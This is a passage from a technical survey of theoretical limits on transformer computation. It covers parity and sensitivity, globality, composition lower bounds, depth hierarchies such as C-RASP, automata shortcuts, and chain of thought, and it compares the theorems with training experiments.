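$$s = \pm\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where *c* sets how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. For 10110, *n* is 6 and *k* is 3. With *c* = 1, *s* is about 0.042 and the network gives "odd" a probability of 51%. With 1,000 tokens, the right answer is ahead of one half by less than one part in a million. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and it made no errors, but its loss approached 1 bit per string, as Hahn's theorem predicts.

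They restore the confidence with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector *x* to

$$\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \varepsilon}}$$

An extra layer writes *s* and −*s* into a vector of *d* numbers that is otherwise zero. If ε = 0, normalisation turns these two entries into $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, however small *s* is, and the output weights can then make the loss as low as desired. Software always uses a small positive ε to avoid dividing by zero. Once *s*<sup>2</sup> is far below ε, the rescaling no longer makes up for the shrinking signal, and the loss rises towards 1 bit again.

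Another remedy is to make attention scores grow with the length of the text. Chiang and Cholak multiply the scores by log *n* and prove that this works for a simpler task, reporting the first bit of a string. If a head gives the first of 1,000 positions a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, the first position receives 0.3% of the attention without the scaling and just over half with it.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, achieve the same for parity with four layers and no layer normalisation. The score at position *k* exceeds every other score by an amount of order *n*<sup>6</sup>, so almost all the attention goes to that position, where the value is +1 if *k* is even and −1 if it is odd. Their position encoding does not depend on the text's length, unlike Chiang and Cholak's *i*/*n*. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform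 transformer for parity*, had already done this with three layers, but without a bound on how fast the encoding grows. The new encoding grows polynomially, which is still fast. One entry is *i*<sup>10</sup>, which reaches 10<sup>30</sup> at position 1,000.

Since parity is outside AC0 and inside TC0, the verdict on transformers depends on how theorists idealise attention:

| Idealisation | Correct at every length | Confident at every length |
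|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention | No | No |
| Softmax, constant precision, rounding after every addition | No | No |
| Softmax, bounded scores, ε > 0 | Yes | No |
| Softmax, layer normalisation with ε = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax, scores that grow with length | Yes | Yes |

### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers, number of heads and position encodings as their hand-built network. None learned parity, and neither did networks with many other settings. They then varied the one weight in their hand-built network that computes *k*/*n*. The loss oscillated so quickly around the correct value that gradient descent, which follows the local slope, could hardly have recovered that value after even a small displacement.

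Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that this fragility is not peculiar to one construction. Their explanation uses average sensitivity. For a function *f* on strings of *n* bits, let *s*(*x*, *f*) be the number of bits in *x* that would change the answer if flipped. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} s(x, f)$$

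Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has the maximum average sensitivity, *n*. For majority with odd *n*, a flip can change the answer only if the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by one. A random string is that close with probability about $2\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, and flipping any of the (*n* + 1)/2 bits with the more common value then changes the answer. Multiplying these gives an average sensitivity of about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

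Sensitivity also limits what a one-layer transformer can express. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that any function such a transformer computes has an average sensitivity of at most $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of log *n*. Majority is close to this limit, but parity far exceeds it, so parity needs at least two layers. Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity with two.

In deeper networks, high sensitivity is possible but costly. Each bit has an influence of order 1/*n* on the output, so the network has to amplify the signal, either with large weights or by dividing by a very small number in layer normalisation. The same amplification applies to any error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin measure the effect by shifting all the weights θ of a network *T*, apart from the position encodings, by a vector Δ of length ρ in a random direction:

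$$S_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho} \left( T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x) \right)^2$$

This is the sharpness of the solution. For a network that answers +1 or −1, they prove that

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty}\, S_{\rho,n} \;\geq\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} - L e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

where the last term is negligible if the vector length *d* is large compared with the number of layers *L*. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1, the error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. However small the change to the weights, the network will on average be about this far off on long enough strings. For majority, the bound is zero or below, so the theorem predicts no such problem. The solutions for parity therefore occupy a tiny volume among all possible weights. The theorem also explains poor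 length generalisation, which is success on inputs longer than any seen in training: a network that is very slightly off may pass on short strings and fail on long ones.

Tasks in the same circuit class can differ in sensitivity. A string has odd parity exactly when most of its 1s have more than half of all the 1s at or before their position. With three 1s, the second and third meet this condition, which is a majority, but with four, only the third and fourth do, which is half. Parity is thus one majority test nested inside another. Transformers easily learn to compute majority and compare positions, and TC0 circuits can chain these steps. But each majority test contributes a sensitivity of order $\sqrt{n}$, and nesting two raises it to order *n*.

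Hahn and Rofin tested the theory by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each task and length. The sharpness for parity rose steadily with length. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, and barely rose with length. In the runs that learned parity at 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. They also trained networks on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by a random function. On the remaining strings, the networks behaved like a less sensitive function than the true one.

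These experiments support the link between sensitivity and sharpness more directly than the link to failed training. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, and the remaining runs show that training can find parity at these lengths. The theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path of gradient descent, and it applies in the limit of long inputs to transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers (2025)* notes that intermediate steps help with parity even though the task is already in TC0, which the theorem accounts for and expressivity does not.

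### Globality

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a different measure of what transformers can learn. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that must be examined together to learn anything useful about the answer, when the number of times each token occurs is already known. Formally, it is the smallest *k* for which some set *S* of *k* positions satisfies

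$$I(X[S], \hat{P}_X; Y) \geq \frac{1}{\text{poly}(n)}$$

Here *I* is mutual information, *X*[*S*] is the tokens at those positions, $\hat{P}_X$ is the histogram of all the tokens and *Y* is the answer. The histogram doesn't add to the globality degree because a transformer can count tokens easily. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance by at least 1/poly(*n*) if and only if the globality degree stays constant as *n* grows.

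Their main evidence is a graph task. The input lists the edges of either one loop of 2*n* points or two separate loops of *n* points, and the network must predict whether two given points are connected. Any *n* − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least *n*. The number of training steps needed rose roughly exponentially with *n* for models of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, and the smallest did not learn the task within 100,000 steps once *n* reached 7. For a variant with three loops, they prove that gradient descent fails under certain assumptions about the network and its training. The other half of the conjecture, that constant globality is enough for learning, has only experimental support.

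Parity over *k* chosen bits out of *n* has a globality degree of *k*, as long as *k* is at most *n*/2. Any *k* − 1 of these bits are independent of the answer, and the histogram does not help. Full parity has a constant globality degree because the histogram gives the total number of 1s, which determines the answer. The conjecture therefore implies no barrier to learning it.

The sensitivity account therefore ranks full parity, with sensitivity *n*, as harder than parity over half of the bits, with sensitivity *n*/2, while the globality account ranks parity over half of the bits as much harder. These rankings don't quite contradict each other, because Abbe and colleagues consider doing slightly better than chance at a given length, while Hahn and Rofin consider keeping a solution exact as strings grow. But a failure on full parity is better evidence for the sensitivity account than for the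 globality account.

### Parity over a few positions

Suppose the parity depends on only three fixed positions in a long string, say the 2nd, 5th and 9th bits. None of the limits on full parity apply to this task, which is called sparse parity. An AC0 circuit can look up the answer in a table with eight rows. Even a hard-attention transformer can compute it, using three heads that each read one bit and a feed-forward block that combines them. The average sensitivity and the globality degree are both 3 at every length. Edelman and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers learn such tasks well.

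The difference is easy to miss when a theorem is cited in a new context. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) labels a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions "sparse parity". He cites as precedent Hahn's theorem, which concerns full parity under hard attention, and takes it to show that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale".

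### Parity as a test of optimality explanations

Suppose a trained transformer does no better than chance at computing the parity of 200-bit strings. An optimality explanation based on expressivity requires that no function in the network's class does better. That is false for soft attention, so the trained network is not the best in its class. Chiang and Cholak's hand-set weights give the right answer at this length, and larger output weights would bring the probability of that answer close to 1.

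An analyst can repair the explanation by adding learnability, meaning whether training finds a solution that the architecture can express, as a separate constraint. This is better than modelling the network with hard attention, where parity is impossible, because choosing that model to fit the network's failure would be the kind of after-the-fact adjustment that makes optimality explanations untestable. Average sensitivity is suitable for the learnability constraint because an analyst can calculate it from the task before training. The resulting explanation would depend on the training procedure as well as the architecture, so a change of optimiser or training data could overturn it, whereas an expressivity limit would hold however the weights were set.

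## Composition and the limits set by width and depth

The TC0 limit is the same for a two-layer network as for a hundred-layer one, whatever the number of attention heads. To find limits that depend on the number of layers and heads, theorists count how many bits attention can carry from one part of a text to another. They have applied this method mainly to function composition, which means applying one function to the output of another.

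Suppose a prompt contains two lists, one giving each person's grandmother and the other each person's birthplace. To find where Ada's grandmother was born, we look up Ada in the first list, find Ruth, and then look up Ruth in the second. If *g* is the first list, *f* is the second and *x* is Ada, the answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)). An AC0 circuit can do this by checking every possible grandmother at once, so an upper bound of AC0 or TC0 gives no reason to expect a transformer to fail at this task.

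### One layer and two lookups

A single attention layer does fail if the lists are long enough, as Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). Let each list have *n* entries, and let the layer have *H* heads that each output *d* numbers of *p* bits. If

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

then no setting of the weights makes the layer answer every such question correctly at the position of the token that names *x*.

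The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the input. Faye holds the list *f*, Grace holds the list *g*, and everyone knows *x*. Xavier has to give the answer. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

1. **Xavier needs *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits from Faye.** Grace can simply send him *g*(*x*), but Faye doesn't know which entry he will need. There are *n*<sup>n</sup> possible lists *f*. If Faye sends fewer than *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, she has fewer than *n*<sup>n</sup> possible messages, so two different lists must produce the same one. These lists differ at some entry *z*. When *g*(*x*) = *z*, Xavier cannot tell which answer is right.
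2. **The layer would let Faye send less.** Each head's output at the query position is a weighted average, which splits into the contributions of the three people's tokens:

$$\frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'}$$

Here *F* is the sum of the value vectors of Faye's tokens, each multiplied by the exponential of its attention score, and *F*′ is the sum of those exponentials. Faye can compute both because the scores depend only on her tokens and *x*. She sends *d* + 1 numbers per head, or *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits in all. Grace does the same. Xavier then adds up the weighted value vectors and the exponentials, divides the first total by the second, and applies the feed-forward block.

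3. **The two steps conflict.** If the layer always gave the right answer, Xavier would have it from fewer than *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* of Faye's bits.

Peng and his co-authors also show that, when the lists are random, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least *R*/(3*n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*), where *R* is the shortfall, *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* − *H*(*d* + 1)*p*. This lower bound never exceeds one third.

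The first list adds almost nothing to the difficulty, since the length of Grace's message isn't counted. The layer fails because it forms its query from the word "Ada" before it has fetched "Ruth". The same limit applies to a single list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token, whose vector does not yet contain the name. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves lower bounds for one layer with unlimited precision on tasks that include composition, so rounding does not explain the failure. The result also has to limit the size of the feed-forward block, since one number of unlimited precision could encode the whole prompt.

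### The bound for an actual model

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 heads per layer. Each outputs 128 numbers, usually stored in 16 bits. One layer can therefore deliver

$$32 \times (128 + 1) \times 16 = 66{,}048 \text{ bits}$$

to a position, and *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* first exceeds this at *n* = 5,335. (The theorem's statement calls *d* the embedding dimension, which is 4,096 in this model and would raise the threshold to about 124,000. But the proof counts the numbers that each head outputs.) If the layer stores its sums in 32 bits, the threshold is just under 10,000.

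Two lists of 5,335 sentences, at eight tokens per sentence, take about 85,000 tokens and would fit in the model's 128,000-token context window. Lists of 8,000 sentences each would roughly fill the window, and at that length the guaranteed error rate for one layer with 16-bit numbers is 12%. These input sizes are realistic, unlike the billions of bits in Hahn's proof for parity.

However, the theorem covers only one-layer transformers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. With a second layer, the network can first bring "Ruth" to the query position and then look up her birthplace. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper models share the weakness and gave anecdotal examples of language models that failed to compose much smaller lists, but their theorem does not explain those failures.

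Adding a second layer can greatly reduce the width needed. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies a similar argument to choosing the next point in a depth-first search, which explores a network of *N* points one branch at a time. A single layer has to deliver on the order of *N*<sup>2</sup> bits to the output position, but with two layers, about *N* log *N* bits per layer are enough.

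### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to any fixed number of layers. Their result concerns decoders, the text-generating transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The task is a chain of *L* lookups. Each result, combined with a part of the question, is the key for the next lookup:

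$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell)$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_L$ are the lists, $i_0$ is the starting item and $w_1, \dots, w_{L-1}$ are the parts of the question. The prompt gives the lists in reverse order of use and ends with the question. Chen and his co-authors prove that an *L*-layer decoder cannot solve this task for a prompt of *n* tokens if

$$Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}}$$

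A network with one layer too few needs a width that grows as a power of *n*. With one more layer, a fixed number of heads is enough, and the dimension of the vectors only needs to grow as a power of log *n*.

The result does not depend on an unproved conjecture because its proof uses the order of the text. In a decoder, the positions holding the list at the start of the prompt cannot receive information about the question at the end. Chen and colleagues therefore model each layer as a round of messages in which the holder of an earlier list answers queries from later positions but remembers none of them. In an encoder, where every position attends to the whole input, a comparable bound would imply much stronger lower bounds for threshold circuits than anyone has proved.

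The proof then repeats Faye's argument layer by layer. After each layer, there is still a large set of versions of the earlier lists that have all sent identical messages to the later positions but allow many values for the intermediate result. After *L* layers, two versions of the last list to be used still give the final position the same information but require different answers. Encoders avoid this limit and can solve the task in a number of layers proportional to log *L*.

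The bound is extremely weak for practical models. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Hdp* is 65,536, or 2<sup>16</sup>. For a two-layer decoder of the same width, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2<sup>4096</sup> tokens. Even for one layer it requires 2<sup>256</sup> tokens, whereas the argument with Faye and Grace works for 5,335 entries. Chen and his co-authors proved that extra width is a poor substitute for a missing layer, but their theorem cannot explain any existing model's errors.

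Related architectures have similar limits. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that adding even 2<sup>3L²</sup> layers of linear attention after each full attention layer does not make up for a missing full layer. Linear attention uses less compute than full attention and keeps a running summary of the text. State-space models, which also carry a fixed-size summary through the text, have a much tighter bound. According to *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026), *L* layers can compose *L* + 3 functions only if *d*<sup>2</sup>*p* is at least of order *N*/*L*<sup>3</sup>, where *N* is the size of the functions' domain.

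### Lookup by doubling

A transformer can sometimes follow a chain of *k* lookups in fewer than *k* layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study a task in which each hop goes from a token to the one just after its most recent earlier occurrence. For example, the sequence *baebcabebdea* ends in *a*. The token after the previous *a* is *b*, so the first hop leads to that *b*. The token after the most recent *b* before that one is *c*, so the second hop leads to *c*.

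A transformer can make *k* hops with

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, one head per layer and vectors of fixed length. The first two layers give every position a pointer to the place one hop away. In the next layer, each position reads the pointer stored at the place its own pointer leads to, and so obtains a pointer that covers two hops. Another layer gives four hops, and another gives eight. Sixteen hops take six layers.

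Doubling works in a decoder because every pointer points to an earlier position, which can compute its own pointer without using later text. In Chen et al.'s task, part of each key appears only in the question at the end, so the positions in the lists cannot combine their lookups beforehand. Two tasks with the same number of steps can therefore need very different depths.

Sanford and his co-authors also show that a narrow network needs a depth of order log *k* when *k* grows as a suitable power of the text's length. This lower bound is conditional on the assumption that computers exchanging messages in rounds need order log *N* rounds to distinguish one loop of *N* points from two loops of *N*/2 points each.

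Networks with two to six layers were trained on sequences of 100 tokens and up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8 and six layers up to 16, and the attention patterns resembled the pointers in the construction. The range doubled with each of these added layers but did not reach everything the formula allows, which for five layers is up to 15 hops.

### Shortcuts to automata

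Doubling also applies to tasks that track a changing state. An automaton reads one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and that symbol. A network could simulate *T* steps with *T* layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than *T*.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer with depth of order log *T* can simulate *T* steps of any finite automaton by combining neighbouring state changes in pairs. Constant depth is enough for the many automata that contain no non-solvable group such as A5, the group of even rearrangements of five objects. A theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks these automata into counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps and memory cells that a symbol can overwrite. A single layer can simulate either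 part. It averages over all positions to simulate a counter, and uses a head that finds the latest overwriting symbol to simulate a memory cell. But the vectors in this construction may have to grow exponentially with the number of states. For automata that do contain a non-solvable group, no constant-depth transformer of polynomial width can do the simulation unless TC0 equals NC1.

Liu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, since seven rounds of pairwise merging are enough to compose 100 permutations. More complex automata needed deeper networks, as expected from the constructions.

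These solutions did not generalise well. Networks that had learned parity on strings where 0 and 1 were equally likely became less accurate when 1s were rarer or more common, and they failed on longer strings. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, made no errors in either case. Liu and co-authors suggest that the transformers counted the 1s and memorised which counts were odd, and so failed on counts that were rare in training.

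A counting solution and a step-by-step solution can have the same loss on the training distribution, in which case the loss alone gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. An optimality explanation can therefore predict that the network will be accurate on strings like those in training, but it needs a further assumption about training to predict how the network will behave on other strings.

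### Depth that grows with the logarithm of length

The logarithmic construction of Liu and his co-authors uses different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a single set of weights is enough for any regular language, the kind of problem that an automaton can solve. Their network repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ times and then applies nine final layers. If each layer may have its own weights, the network needs only

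$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers for strings of up to *n* symbols. A 32-layer network can thus handle any regular language up to 64 symbols, and an 80-layer network up to 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which ignores the rounding up.)

They obtain a similar result for graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a route leads from one point to another. The network first records which pairs of points have a direct link. It then repeatedly marks two points *i* and *j* as connected if some third point *k* is connected to both, and each repetition doubles the maximum route length covered. This takes 18 + 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ layers for *n* points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. But the construction also needs *n*<sup>3</sup> blank tokens as working space, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10<sup>28</sup>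 for 2.1 billion. Context length would therefore become the limit long before depth did.

Extra width is far less useful. A network of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the text. If TC0 differs from NC1, such a network can multiply permutations from A5 at every length only if its width grows faster than any polynomial.

Merrill and Sabharwal measured both effects by training transformers on 100 million sequences from A5. For each network, they recorded the last position *n* at which it still gave the correct running product at least 95% of the time, and they kept the best run for each size. With the width fixed at 512 and the depth *d* varying from 6 to 24 layers, the results lay close to the line

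$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad (r^2 = 0.93)$$

With the depth fixed at 6 and the width *w* varying from 128 to 1,024, they found

$$n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7 \qquad (r^2 = 0.98)$$

According to these fits, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 handles about 23 permutations. Raising the depth to 24 extends this to about 310. A six-layer network would need a width of about 2<sup>49</sup> to match that, although this figure extrapolates far beyond the four widths tested.

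Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the measured 4.8 layers per doubling of length is close to the 4 layers in their construction. The total depths differ more. For 310 permutations, the construction needs 41 layers, whereas the trained networks needed about 24. If the trends continued, the two depths would be equal only at about 67 million permutations. The construction shows that its depth is sufficient, not that it is necessary, and the trained networks evidently reached shallower solutions at these lengths, at least by the 95% standard. Theory predicted the logarithmic shape and roughly the slope, but the actual lengths had to come from the data.

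### C-RASP and the exact depth a language needs

C-RASP is a small programming language that gives exact depth requirements for one version of the transformer. Each line of a program computes a number or a truth value for every position in a string. A line can test which symbol is at that position, combine truth values with AND and NOT, and add or compare numbers. The only operation that uses information from other positions is #[φ], which counts the positions up to and including the current one where the condition φ holds.

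A C-RASP program can check whether brackets match by testing two conditions at the end of the string:

$$\#[\text{open}] = \#[\text{close}], \qquad \#\big[\,\#[\text{open}] < \#[\text{close}]\,\big] = 0$$

The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second requires that no prefix of the string contains more closing brackets than opening ones. A program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another, which is two here.

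The nested majority test for parity is not a C-RASP program. It compares the number of 1s up to each position with the total number of 1s, and a C-RASP program cannot count the 1s after the current position.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that C-RASP programs of depth *k* recognise the same languages as transformers with *k* layers. These transformers use soft attention, attend only to earlier positions and have no position encodings. They store numbers in a fixed number of bits but do not round the sums inside attention, so their attention weights do not vanish in long texts.

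For each depth *k*, Yang and his co-authors then found a language that a program of depth *k* can recognise but no program of depth *k* − 1 can. This language, *L*<sub>k</sub>, is the set of strings with *k* alternating blocks of *a*s and *b*s, starting with *a*. For example, *aabbba* is in *L*<sub>3</sub>.

The proof reduces a program's depth one level at a time. A string traces a path on a grid, one step right for each *a* and one step up for each *b*. Each innermost comparison of counts corresponds to a straight line that divides the grid. A large enough grid contains a big rectangle that none of these lines cross. If we fix the beginning and end of the string so that the rest of the path stays inside the rectangle, every innermost comparison has a constant value there, and we can remove it. Repeating this leaves a program of depth one, which only compares totals and so cannot detect the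 order of symbols in the free part of the string. Swapping a block of *a*s with a block of *b*s there changes the number of blocks, and therefore whether the string is in the language, without changing the program's answer.

The experiment used an easier version of the task, in which the network reads a string from *L*<sub>k</sub> and predicts at every position which symbols may come next. Since the string is always valid, this takes two fewer layers, so the theory predicts that *k* − 2 layers are necessary and sufficient. The networks were trained on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested on strings of up to 400. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position.

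| Language | Predicted depth | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy at predicted depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*<sub>4</sub> | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| *L*<sub>5</sub> | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| *L*<sub>6</sub> | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| *L*<sub>7</sub> | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| *L*<sub>8</sub> | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| *L*<sub>9</sub> | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| *L*<sub>10</sub> | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| *L*<sub>11</sub> | 9 | 31% | 96% |
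| *L*<sub>12</sub> | 10 | 27% | 62% |

Up to *L*<sub>11</sub>, accuracy jumps clearly at the predicted depth. At *L*<sub>12</sub>, a ten-layer network could solve the task, but training did not produce one that does. The scores of 75% and 77% below the predicted depth are consistent with the theorem, which implies only that a network with too few layers makes an error on some string.

The match holds for a simplified transformer on artificial languages. Yang and colleagues proved a similar hierarchy for common position encodings, using a different series of languages, but left these encodings out of the experiment because they expected the limits to appear only in extremely long inputs. The match also depends on how precision is defined. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) matches fixed-precision transformers to a smaller language, C-RASP<sub>+</sub>, which can compare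 counts with constants but not with each other.

C-RASP also helps to predict length generalisation. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language is in C-RASP. In its experiments, transformers kept their accuracy on much longer strings for languages in C-RASP and quickly lost it for the others. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for the training strings, either for C-RASP programs in general or for transformers with two or more layers. There is an exponential bound on that length for C-RASP<sub>+</sub>.

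### Precision compared with membership in TC0

Every language *L*<sub>k</sub> is in AC0, so the TC0 bound on transformers gives no reason to expect any of the failures in the table. For A5, the bound predicts failure only beyond some unknown length, so an analyst can reconcile it with almost any finite set of results. For example, an analyst could say that the limit might explain a network's failure on 20 permutations, but could also explain success on 100 by placing the limit further out.

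The C-RASP hierarchy theorem would be false if a five-layer network of the right kind solved *L*<sub>8</sub> at every length. If a six-layer network fails on *L*<sub>8</sub>, the cause must be training, as it is for the ten-layer network on *L*<sub>12</sub>. But no finite test can show that a network succeeds at every length, and the theorem does not determine how often the best five-layer network would err on strings of 400 symbols. An optimality explanation would need that error rate to predict the scores in the table's third column.

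## Chain of thought as added serial computation

All the limits so far apply to a single forward pass. But on a hard problem, a language model usually writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens that it reads back before it answers. Each token takes one forward pass, and each pass can build on the tokens before it. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore take one more consecutive step for each token it writes. An optimality explanation of such a model has to state a token budget as well as an architecture, because the set of feasible programs depends on both.

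### One token per step

The five cups from the A5 word problem show how this works. Instruction *r* moves the first cup to the end of the row, and instruction *t* moves it to third place. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order after each instruction. Suppose that the vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 possible orders, and that the prompt is *r*, *r*, *t*, *r*, *t* followed by an equals sign:

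| Pass | Latest order | Next instruction | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | *r* | BCDEA |
| 2 | BCDEA | *r* | CDEAB |
| 3 | CDEAB | *t* | DECAB |
| 4 | DECAB | *r* | ECABD |
| 5 | ECABD | *t* | CAEBD |

In every pass, an attention head fetches the next instruction, which is always five positions before the latest token. The feed-forward block then looks up the new order in a 120-entry table, which has one entry for each combination of an order and an instruction. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 passes but no extra layers.

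Later passes can also read the vectors that earlier passes computed, but each layer reads only the output of the layer below it. Once a computation has reached the last layer, it can continue only through the written token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, which is enough for the order of five cups (6.9 bits). The order of a shuffled deck of 52 cards takes 226 bits, so a model that tracks one needs at least 14 tokens to write it down.

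### What chains of different lengths add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on unlimited tapes. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens for an input of length *n*. They proved that

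$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve within the given number of steps or tape cells, up to a constant factor. A Turing machine can also reproduce the whole chain in about *t*(*n*)<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. Together, these bounds give a ladder:

| Tokens written | What transformers can solve | Known limit |
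|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Not the A5 word problem, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L | Not directed graph connectivity, unless L = NL |
| About *n* | All regular languages, including the A5 word problem | Not all context-free languages, unless a computer can parse them in about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps |
| About *n*<sup>2</sup> | Directed graph connectivity | Only problems solvable in about *n*<sup>4</sup> steps |
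| Any polynomial | Exactly the problems in PTIME | Nothing outside PTIME |

L contains the problems that a computer can solve with about log *n* bits of working memory, and NL contains those it could solve with the same memory if it always guessed correctly. Context-free languages have nested phrases, as programming languages do.

The limits in the right-hand column hold for log-precision transformers in general, but the constructions that show what a chain adds need further idealisations: average-hard attention, attention from each position only to earlier positions and not to itself, and layer normalisation that can be applied to a chosen part of a vector.

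The last of these matters for memory. To imitate a Turing machine, each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. The transformer then has to know which symbol the machine will read next, so it looks for the last token that wrote to the same tape cell. A head that averages all the moves up to token *i* obtains the cell's number divided by *i*, and this divisor changes from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal remove it with the function

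$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)}{\|(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)\|}$$

For cell number *c*, φ(*c*/*i*, 1/*i*) is the same vector for every *i*. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cell numbers match and less than 1 otherwise, so hard attention selects the right cell. But the margin is small, with a dot product of 0.997 for cells 3 and 4 and about 1 − 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for cells 1,000 and 1,001.

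Merrill and Sabharwal did not find any concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain helps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that such a chain leaves a constant-precision transformer in AC0 and a log-precision one with fixed-point numbers in TC0. If the tokens are binary, a chain of *c* log<sub>2</sub> *n* tokens has only *n*<sup>c</sup> possible contents. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the transformer would generate. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a ten-token chain has 1,024 possible contents. A chain as long as the input has 2<sup>1000</sup>, so the argument no longer applies.

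Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, each the output of one gate. The position encoding stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the feed-forward block applies AND, OR or NOT. For example, to compute "*b* and not *a*" for *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the transformer first writes 1 for "not *a*", then reads that 1 together with *b* and writes 1 for the answer.

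The vectors need only about log *n* numbers, enough to tell the positions apart. But each input length may have its own position encoding, which contains the whole circuit, so this is a weaker claim about a single network than Merrill and Sabharwal's, whose transformer works at every length. The result still shows that the gain from a chain doesn't depend on high precision, since the same kind of network without a chain is confined to AC0.

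### Low precision and summarised chains

Soft attention could exploit a margin of 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> only if the network multiplied its attention scores by about 10<sup>13</sup>. Actual models also store numbers with limited precision. Li and colleagues point out that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it cannot spread its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens.

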